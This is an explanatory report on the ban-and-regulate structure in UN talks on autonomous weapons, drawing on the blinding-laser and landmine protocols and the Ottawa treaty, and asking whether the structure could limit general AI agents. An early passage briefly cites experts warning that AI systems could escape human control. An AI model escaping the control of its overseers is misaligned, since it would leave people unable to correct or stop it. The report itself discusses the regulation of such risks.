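# The ban-and-regulate structure in UN autonomous weapons talks as a model for limits on AI agents

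## Two-tier rules, autonomous weapons and general AI agents

Many governments in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have converged on a two-tier approach. A two-tier rule defines a class of systems, prohibits some of them outright and permits the rest under conditions. For autonomous weapons, it would ban those whose effects people cannot control and place conditions on all the others. It is an open question whether the same approach could also set limits on AI agents, the programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

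Some observers already connect autonomous weapons with general AI. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported the outcome of the November 2026 talks alongside warnings from some experts that AI systems could escape human control. At a Geneva side event that September, listed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the organisers compared the general AI laws of the European Union and South Korea to find ways to put human control into practice in weapons too. Whether the comparison between weapons and general AI holds depends on details of the rule that the phrase "ban some, regulate the rest" leaves out.

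### What a two-tier rule consists of

*Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the two tiers. States would ban certain types and uses of autonomous weapons (the prohibition tier) and place limits and requirements on the development and use of all others (the regulation tier).

In more formal terms, let X be the class of systems that the rule covers and let T be a test. The prohibition tier is the set P of members of X that meet the test:

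P = {x ∈ X : T(x)}

Systems in X but outside P fall in the regulation tier, where people may make or use them only if they meet a list of conditions. The rule doesn't cover anything outside X. A two-tier rule therefore sorts systems into three groups, and the group it doesn't cover can matter as much as the group it bans.

A town that wants to ban dangerous dogs from its park and require a lead for the others must first define a dog. If the definition leaves out wolf hybrids, the animals that worried people most may be allowed in without a lead. The town then needs a test for "dangerous", such as breed, a record of bites, or failure to come when called. A warden can apply a breed test at a glance, but it will exclude many gentle dogs. A recall test is closer to the actual worry, but somebody has to run it. Finally, the town must decide whether to judge the dog in general or its behaviour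 in each situation. A terrier that obeys in an empty field may bolt beside a playground. Banning the terrier would keep it out of both places, while a ban on releasing any dog that its owner cannot call back in those surroundings would keep it on the lead only near the playground.

That last choice changes the form of the rule. A test of circumstances applies to a system in a particular situation, so the same system can be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another. A ban on the system itself has an obvious justification if the system would be unlawful in every situation. It can also make sense when some uses would be harmless but lawmakers doubt that users will keep to them, or that anyone could check whether they do.

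SIPRI's phrase "types and uses" covers both kinds of test, which is one reason agreement on two tiers settles less than it might seem to. Laura Bruun, a SIPRI researcher, wrote on a Red Cross blog that states were converging on the two-tier structure while still debating what each tier should contain.

### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. As UNODA explains, the main text contains general provisions, including the rules for joining and for adding new protocols. The bans and restrictions on particular weapons are in five annexed protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

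Two of the protocols show the difference between banning a weapon and restricting its use. Protocol I bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with undetectable fragments, whatever the target or place. Protocol III lets armed forces keep incendiary weapons but forbids, among other things, making civilians the object of attack with them.

A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. In June 2024, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2024), the convention had 127 parties, of which 110 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 98 the one on explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a new protocol on a category of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, and a binding rule on autonomous weapons could be added this way.

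Since 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group) has done the detailed work. Despite its name, it is made up of government delegations rather than independent specialists. All parties to the convention may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant delegates were to agree on what a rule should contain before anyone decided whether it would be legally binding.

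In 2024, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft known as the rolling text because he revised it as the talks went on. In a speech on the work, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he said the general approach was to ask what a future instrument should prohibit and what it should regulate instead. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and the elements it agreed on in September 2026 keep this two-part design.

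Both the group and the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that most countries at the convention's review conference in December 2021 wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, and that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main states that prevented this. AP noted that any text that does get adopted is likely to contain only what every state will accept.

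There is still a case for the method. In den Bosch argued when presenting the agreed elements that the convention lets states with different security outlooks and technological capabilities deal with each other directly, according to a machine transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A treaty drafted without the main military powers would have stronger terms, but it would bind those powers only if they chose to join.

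Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, with the CCW, where one objecting nation can block a mandate. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, although Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked a decision.

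An Assembly resolution is easier to adopt than a protocol but has less legal force. The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, though it may make recommendations that help the law to develop. A protocol binds every state that consents to it. Still, a precise recommendation can have an effect even without creating an obligation, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law*.

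The expert group's elements are neither a protocol nor a resolution. In the final week of drafting, the French delegate reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### The law that already applies

While the talks continue, autonomous weapons remain subject to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which governs weapons whatever technology they use. Its obligations rest on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Machines have no obligations under it, as the expert group provisionally agreed in the December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025).

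The principle of **distinction** requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object's status can change quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

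The proportionality rule prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to make this comparison beforehand, which requires some idea of what the weapon will hit and where.

The rule on precautions in attack requires people who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, which is hard to do with a weapon that nobody can recall.

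The same body of law prohibits both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and unlawful everywhere, if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. An indiscriminate attack may involve a lawful weapon, such as artillery fired blindly into a town. The draft ban covers the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and the ICRC linked it to both prohibitions. "Uncontrollable" can therefore describe a weapon's design or the circumstances in which it is used.

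### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and as a general AI agent

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack a target on its own after a person activates it. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

A current example of an autonomous weapon is a loitering munition in its autonomous mode. This flying explosive waits over a predefined area until its onboard sensors locate a target, then attacks. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* also describes using these munitions with an operator on the ground who locates the target. If the operator also decides to strike, the munition is not acting as an autonomous weapon, although it may look the same from outside. A remotely piloted drone is also not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses the target and decides when to fire.

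A weapon can count as autonomous without using artificial intelligence. It can follow fixed instructions and still act without an operator, and UNODA includes landmines among weapons with autonomous functions because they work by a trigger mechanism once someone has armed them. An autonomous weapon can also have some human input. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon is not excluded just because an operator set the target's parameters in advance.

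Which weapons the rules would cover still depends on small differences in wording. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) refers to weapons that use "sensor suites and computer algorithms" to identify a target independently, which seems to exclude a simple pressure mine. Sari (2026), a study of target selection, compares an older formula, weapons that "select and engage" targets, with the chair's formula, which adds "identify". If a weapon must perform all three tasks to qualify, the rule might not cover a system that chooses among possible targets identified by a human and then fires. A government that wants room to develop such systems therefore has a reason to care whether the rule includes "identify".

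A general AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can take a goal in ordinary language, read files, write and run programs, look at the results and try again. Anthropic built it for software work, but the same abilities let it sort records or analyse data. A spam filter is not a general agent, since it does one job, and neither is a chatbot that only answers a question and stops.

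A rule on autonomous weapons starts from a known kind of harm, because attack is part of how these weapons are defined. The definition of a general AI agent does not indicate what harm it might do, or whether it will do any, which makes the comparison with weapons uneven.

Lawmakers can regulate AI with *capability limits* or *use rules*. A capability limit applies because of what a system can do, regardless of its use. It may rely on a proxy such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce the system. For example, lawmakers could require a licence for every model above a set amount of training compute. A use rule applies because of how or where somebody uses a system. A ban on letting software refuse a loan without human review would be a rule of this kind.

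Limits on an AI agent's capabilities resemble a ban on a weapon itself, and rules on the agent's use resemble a ban on using a weapon in certain circumstances, but the match is rough. In the weapons talks, a test of circumstances concerns whether people can foresee and limit the effects of an attack. A use rule for AI may cover only the purpose or the setting, and a system can stay within an approved purpose while its user has very little control over what it does.

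### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

The dates below come from UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* and Digital Watch for the earlier years, and from UN meeting pages, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) for the later ones.

- **13–16 May 2014:** first informal CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
- **2015 and 2016:** second and third informal meetings.
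- **2016:** Fifth Review Conference establishes the expert group.
- **13–17 November 2017:** first session of the expert group.
- **2018:** the group affirms ten guiding principles.
- **2019:** the group adds an eleventh, and the CCW parties adopt the full set.
- **13–17 December 2021:** Sixth Review Conference, which ends without a mandate to negotiate.
- **2023:** CCW parties ask the group to formulate elements of an instrument.
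- **December 2023:** General Assembly resolution 78/241.
- **6 August 2024:** report of the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons.
- **26–30 August 2024:** expert group session at which the chair introduces the rolling text.
- **2 December 2024:** General Assembly resolution 79/62.
- **12–13 May 2025:** informal consultations in New York.
- **2–6 March 2026:** first expert group session of the year.
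- **4 September 2026:** the group adopts its final report, with the agreed elements, by consensus.
- **October 2026:** the General Assembly's First Committee approves a resolution calling for negotiations.
- **16–21 November 2026:** Seventh Review Conference, which gives the group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument of undecided legal force.

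## Landmines and blinding lasers as earlier cases

The CCW already contains two protocols that ban some weapons in a class and set conditions on the others. Its parties adopted one on blinding lasers in 1995 and a revised one on mines in 1996. But less than two years after the revised mine protocol, 122 countries signed a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

### Blinding lasers and the words "specifically designed"

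Armed forces use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disrupt enemy sensors. Some of these lasers can also destroy a person's eyesight, so a ban on every laser capable of blinding would prohibit much ordinary equipment. In January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson opposed a laser protocol for this reason, arguing that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The CCW's first review conference still adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

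The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. The protocol defines seriously disabling as sight worse than 20/200 on an eye chart with both eyes open.

All other military lasers fall in the regulation tier. Under Article 2, armed forces must take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with them, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts from the ban any blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use, such as an attack on optical equipment. If a laser hits a tank's gunsight and blinds the soldier looking through it, the attacker has not necessarily broken the ban.

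Whether the ban on blinding lasers covers a device depends on what the device was designed to do. A rangefinder and an anti-eye weapon might emit equally dangerous beams, but only the anti-eye weapon is unlawful. The ban also applies if blinding is just one of a weapon's combat functions, so a manufacturer can't make an anti-eye weapon lawful by adding a rangefinder to it.

This wording met Matheson's objection by keeping the lasers he wanted to protect lawful, and it probably made the ban easier to accept. But it also made the ban harder to enforce. An inspector can measure a beam's power but has to infer the weapon's purpose from its specifications, test records and the way it aims. A developer who wants a blinding weapon also has a reason to describe the blinding as incidental.

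### What the 1996 mine rules ban and what they allow

The mine rules are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one that is "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present, comes close or touches it, and that will injure, incapacitate or kill. When Austria joined, it declared its understanding that "primarily" means an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off if somebody tampers with it (the declaration is in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database). The mine definition therefore depends on a weapon's main purpose, whereas the laser ban applies even if blinding is only a secondary purpose.

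The protocol bans some mines wherever soldiers put them, most clearly anti-personnel mines that clearance teams cannot find, for example because they are almost entirely plastic. To count as detectable, a mine must give commonly available detection equipment a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single piece. Manufacturers have had to build the metal into every mine made since 1 January 1997. Soldiers may attach it to older mines before laying them, as long as it is hard to remove. The protocol also prohibits mines with a mechanism designed to explode in response to a mine detector.

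The rule for detectable anti-personnel mines depends on how they are placed and whether they reliably stop working after a while. The table shows the main combinations.

| How the mine is placed | Reliably stops working | Does not reliably stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Laid by hand | Lawful outside a fenced area | Lawful only in a marked, protected area that soldiers monitor, and clear before they abandon it |
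| Fired from a distance or dropped from an aircraft | Lawful if the armed force records the location | Unlawful everywhere |

The general duties to spare civilians apply to all four cases, and armed forces must also warn civilians in advance unless circumstances prevent it.

The protocol bans mines scattered by artillery unless they have a reliable timer. It applies the same standard to mines laid by hand as a condition, and accepts a guarded fence as a substitute. The rules differ because soldiers who lay mines by hand can put up a fence and guard it, while nobody can easily fence off ground on which artillery has just scattered mines.

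The fencing rule has exceptions. If an enemy attack drives soldiers out of the area, they do not have to guard or clear it until they regain control. Certain mines that throw fragments in one direction need no fence for up to 72 hours, provided the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

### The reliability standard for a field of 10,000 mines

Under the technical annex to Amended Protocol II, each remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a self-destruction mechanism and a backup that permanently disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The annex defines "reliably" with two figures. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms combined, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

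Suppose an armed force scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate:

- **After 30 days:** 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines at most may have failed to self-destruct.
- **After 120 days:** 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines at most may still work.

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct and none of them explodes later, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. If a better self-destruction mechanism left only 500 mines, the backup could still leave ten working, so it would have to disable only 490, or 98%.

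The standard permits more danger than the figure of ten suggests. All 10,000 mines may be live for most of the first month. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, and a clearance team cannot safely assume that any particular mine will not explode. Because the limit is a proportion, a force that scattered a million mines could lawfully leave 1,000 of them working after 120 days.

Even so, the annex shows that states can write a regulation tier in measurable terms. Governments can test a batch of mines and count how many still work, whereas they may argue indefinitely about whether a weapon's effects are "controllable". The standard also gives engineers a definite specification to design to.

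The main objection is that test conditions differ from those in battle. The annex covers how manufacturers design and build mines, but it doesn't set a failure rate for a particular war. The same objection was raised over cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives. Governments that wanted to keep them proposed limits such as a failure rate below 1%. According to a United Nations account of the treaty that eventually banned them, supporters of a ban replied that combat hardly ever reproduces test conditions, because soldiers fire in haste or panic and the munitions catch in foliage or land on soft ground. A limit on how often AI agents may fail would have a similar gap between testing and use.

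Showing that a failure rate is very low also takes many tests. If a mine's failure rate were one in a thousand, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower than that would therefore take roughly 3,000 tests of complete mines without a failure. Testing parts separately could reduce the number, but it adds assumptions about whether the parts fail independently.

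### The move from restrictions to a ban

Anti-personnel mines remained lawful under the 1996 rules, which supporters of a ban saw as the basic defect. Other details weakened the protocol further. The duty to fence mined areas lapsed when an enemy attack forced soldiers out, even though civilians might later return. Governments could also delay the reliability rules for existing mines, and the detectability rule for older ones, for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus made a declaration under the reliability part of this clause in 2004.

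Some wars may also fall outside the protocol entirely. According to *Déjà Vu*, an Articles of War analysis of American landmine policy, the protocol would not bind the United States in a conflict with a non-party such as North Korea unless that country accepted and applied the rules.

Supporters of a total ban on landmines could not get one through the CCW, where any opponent could block it. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated the Ottawa treaty outside the convention. An encyclopedia article, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, attributes the treaty to the failure to get a ban through the CCW. The treaty dates from September 1997, less than 17 months after states had revised the CCW's mine protocol. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would also like to negotiate outside the CCW.

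The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its parties must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. The ban applies even if a mine has a reliable timer that limits how long it stays active, or if the mined area is fenced. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

Governments that opposed the ban could no longer block it, but they could decline to join. China, Russia and the United States stayed out (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, International Centre for Defence and Security, 2026). The United States argued that its forces still needed the mines on the Korean peninsula. *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (Boursorama, 2026) counts 35 states that have not joined, including India and Israel.

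The treaty has still changed a great deal. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 parties have cleared all known anti-personnel mines from their territory. The treaty may also have influenced governments outside it. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States produced no new landmines and used the prohibited kind only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It is harder to establish whether the treaty caused this restraint, because American presidents also had their own policies on mines.

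Casualty figures are a poor test of the ban because some of the harm comes from old weapons and some from forces that never accepted the treaty. Mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Myanmar, which is not a party to the treaty, had the most casualties of any country, with 1,891.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five European countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). The treaty requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

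A departing state must explain its reasons, and all five pointed to the threat from Russia. In its notice in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia argued that anti-personnel mines, combined with other weapons, could help slow an invasion. Finland wanted to prepare for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). Poland had earlier told the other parties that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided." In its notice in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it argued more generally that an enemy outside the treaty could exploit the "military asymmetry" that Poland's own restraint created.

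The timing also had a legal reason. A country that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Delval and Rogers argue that Russia's neighbours left while they still could because they had seen this rule keep Ukraine bound. Ukraine cannot withdraw during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. The other parties rejected this at their meeting that December. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when it joined, but Delval and Rogers find this hard to sustain because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war.

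Experts disagree about how useful anti-personnel mines are. The ICRC post *Anti personnel mines the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war* (2025) argues that the military case for them tends to overlook battlefield realities and the harm to people. Delval and Rogers, however, describe a Russian defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, whose dense minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Their account covers landmines in general, along with trenches and other obstacles, so it is evidence that minefields are useful but does not show how much anti-personnel mines contributed.

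Countries have responded to insecurity in different ways. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026 during an armed conflict, though it had earlier cited its security situation as a reason to stay out. Its accession brought the number of parties to 162. Lebanon is heavily contaminated with mines and said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported them, so it had less to give up than a country planning to lay them along a border.

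### Whether restrictions delay a ban

Opponents of a ban can use a regulation tier to argue that the problem with their weapon has been fixed. For example, adding a timer to a mine seems to address the objection that mines last too long. The United States still distinguishes between persistent and non-persistent mines. According to Abramson, a December 2025 memo from its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lets commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" landmines, without geographic limits. The Ottawa treaty prohibits these mines as well. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions similarly proposed a reliability limit in place of a ban.

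Negotiations over restrictions can also go on for years without producing a rule. After the Ottawa treaty, CCW delegates kept negotiating over anti-vehicle mines. A coordinator's paper in the UNODA document library shows that in 2006 they were still divided over how detectable those mines should be and how long they should remain active, two questions that states had settled for anti-personnel mines ten years earlier.

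The dates of the Ottawa treaty are the best evidence that restrictions do not always hold back a ban. States agreed a total ban on anti-personnel mines soon after they had revised the restrictions, and disappointment with those restrictions may have helped the campaign. The ban depended on enough governments being willing to negotiate in another forum without the main military powers.

The restrictions also give some protection to people living near a minefield laid by a country that rejects the ban. The United States accepted Amended Protocol II but not the Ottawa treaty. When the Baltic states and Poland were considering leaving the Ottawa treaty, Articles of War's *Cluster Munitions and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* noted that many of the states that leave would also still be bound by the CCW's conditions on mines.

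This fallback might make withdrawal easier, because a government can leave the ban and still claim to follow strict rules. The withdrawal notices give this only limited support, since Estonia and Poland both promised to respect international humanitarian law but neither mentioned the CCW's mine rules.

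## Where rival proposals for autonomous weapons put the ban

Most governments in the talks had accepted that some autonomous weapons should be banned and others regulated before they agreed on which to ban. Between 2021 and 2025, the Red Cross, a group of European states, China, and the United States with its allies each proposed a version of this structure. The broadest ban covers every autonomous weapon that targets people, while the narrowest may cover no weapon an army would want to build.

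### The origin of the term "two-tier approach"

The ICRC proposed the structure before it had a settled name. On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states rule out two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the design and use of all the others. After delegates held informal online discussions that June, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, described "clear movement towards a two-tier structure" among many states in its *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 2*. The states still disagreed about some of the boundaries and about whether to write a treaty or a list of best practices.

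Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 thought this was a major political achievement. He wrote in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) that people had often talked past each other in earlier years.

France and Germany pressed for the approach early, submitting *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) to the expert group. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* (2022) reported that they had called for "a two-tier approach" that would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. In the summer of 2022, they and five other European states used the term themselves when they asked the expert group to seek consensus on the approach.

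In 2022, the two-tier approach was still one option among several. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) also lists a binding treaty, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing law, and no further legal measures. But by 2024 the United States was describing its own proposal as two-tier, even though it opposed opening treaty negotiations. A government could therefore support the approach without committing to any new law.

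### Banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people

The ICRC's proposal starts from how an autonomous weapon selects targets. The weapon's software contains a target profile, a general description such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match, so its user may not know what it will hit.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons if "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", though "sufficiently" sets no exact threshold. The ban would apply to a weapon whose developers cannot predict its behaviour. It would also apply to a well-understood weapon if a commander sent it somewhere its effects became unpredictable, because the wording covers how people use weapons as well as how they design them.

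The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". A sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line would be unlawful, however accurate it was. A weapon that targets tanks would presumably stay lawful, even though tanks have people inside, because its target profile describes the vehicle.

All other autonomous weapons would fall in the regulation tier. The ICRC suggests limiting the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. It would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. Limits on time and area help because less can change between launch and strike. The ICRC would also require supervision by a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

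By August 2026, the expert group's draft report contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The limit on targets had been in the May and December 2025 versions of the rolling text. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but it asked for both the ban and the limit in any binding instrument.

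The new wording of the ban on targeting people covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1996 mine rules. The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person, including drones that look for human shapes from the air.

The ICRC's main argument for this ban is that a soldier's legal status can change in seconds. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but they may still match a weapon's profile for "enemy soldier". The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking that law. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

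This argument depends partly on what sensors can do. A developer could claim that software will one day recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened young soldier. They would still have to show that it works in smoke, at night, and against people who have a reason to fake surrender. The concern about police use would also remain, since human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort.

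### Banning weapons outside human control

The European and Chinese proposals both focus on how much control humans keep over a weapon. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) defined "fully" autonomous weapons as those able to act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command. France wanted to exclude remotely piloted and merely automated weapons from the rules.

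France's Defence Ethics Committee, in *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), defined fully autonomous weapons by their ability to change their own rules of operation, which means they might depart from the limits their users had set. A commentary in War on the Rocks called this definition very narrow and noted that no such weapons existed yet.

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed outlawing autonomous weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". States would promise not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use these weapons. The expert group's report for 2022 lists Italy as an eighth sponsor.

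The European regulation tier is much more detailed than the ban. States would have to test each weapon and review its legality, and commanders would set limits on time and area to suit the situation. The people responsible would need to understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. A person would have to approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters. Someone would also have to be able to deactivate the weapon, unless this was technically impossible.

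The problem with the European ban is that it covers only weapons "completely" outside human control. A soldier who launches a weapon has exercised some control over it, and the officer who gave the order belongs to a chain of command. A weapon could therefore fly unsupervised for a week without being completely outside human control. Article 36 argued that the wording drew no useful boundary and was a "political and intellectual dead end". It wanted the sponsors to build on their conditions for human control instead.

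The sponsors' reasoning also has a gap. They argue that weapons nobody can use lawfully are already prohibited in effect, and conclude that weapons completely outside human control are unlawful. This follows only if no weapon can be used lawfully without human control. Many governments probably believe that, but the United States, for one, prefers to speak of human judgement and has criticised the focus on control.

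China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
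- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The criteria are cumulative. The list itself is open-ended, since the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five, but China proposes to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Using the initials L, A, T, I and E for the five, the test is:

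T(x) = L(x) ∧ A(x) ∧ T₁(x) ∧ I(x) ∧ E(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and T₁ stands for impossibility of termination. The ban does not cover a weapon that lacks any one of the five characteristics. If states added a sixth to this open-ended list and still required all of them, the ban could only become narrower, although open-ended lists usually make rules broader.

Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Some weapons fall into neither category. For example, a weapon that nobody can recall but that reliably distinguishes tanks from buses doesn't have all five characteristics that would make it unacceptable, and it doesn't meet the conditions for an acceptable weapon either. China's paper doesn't explain what should happen to it. For acceptable weapons, China would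 let each country choose its own measures.

Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the threshold leaves out many of the weapons Beijing is developing. He found that China kept the same threshold in its contributions to the expert group through 2025. In a paper that November, China (2025) supported further work in the group but neither repeated nor withdrew the five characteristics.

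### Banning weapons that could never comply with existing law

In March 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. By 2025 the proposal had eleven sponsors, including Poland and the three Baltic states (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

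The draft articles restate the existing rule against using inherently indiscriminate weapons, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and any others that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They apply this rule to design by prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, spread terror among them, or carry out attacks in which the harm to civilians would invariably be excessive. They also prohibit weapons designed for attacks for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible, which comes close to the European ban.

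This ban covers weapons that nobody could use lawfully "under any circumstances". A weapon that is far too dangerous to use in a city is not banned if a commander could use it lawfully in some stretch of desert or open sea.

The six governments leave the rest to regulation. Combatants may rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, taking into account how well the functions are expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, weigh the expected harm to civilians and consider precautions such as warnings. States should train their personnel and investigate possible violations of the law. The draft ends with a statement that it creates no new legal obligation.

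In November 2025, a much larger group backed the chair's rolling text as a basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the working paper CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5 on behalf of 42 parties to the convention, including themselves, and two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, associated themselves with it. A group of 42 states had announced the same position in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

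The 42 parties include every sponsor of the 2022 European paper except the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the expert group. They do not include China or any of the eleven sponsors of the draft articles. The working paper therefore shows broad support for the rolling text, but not from the states behind two of the main rival proposals.

WP.5 has no test of its own for what to ban. It describes the rolling text as following the "widely supported" two-tier approach, so the ban to compare with the other proposals is the one in the rolling text. Under the summer 2026 draft, as summarised by the ICRC, states would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by" international humanitarian law.

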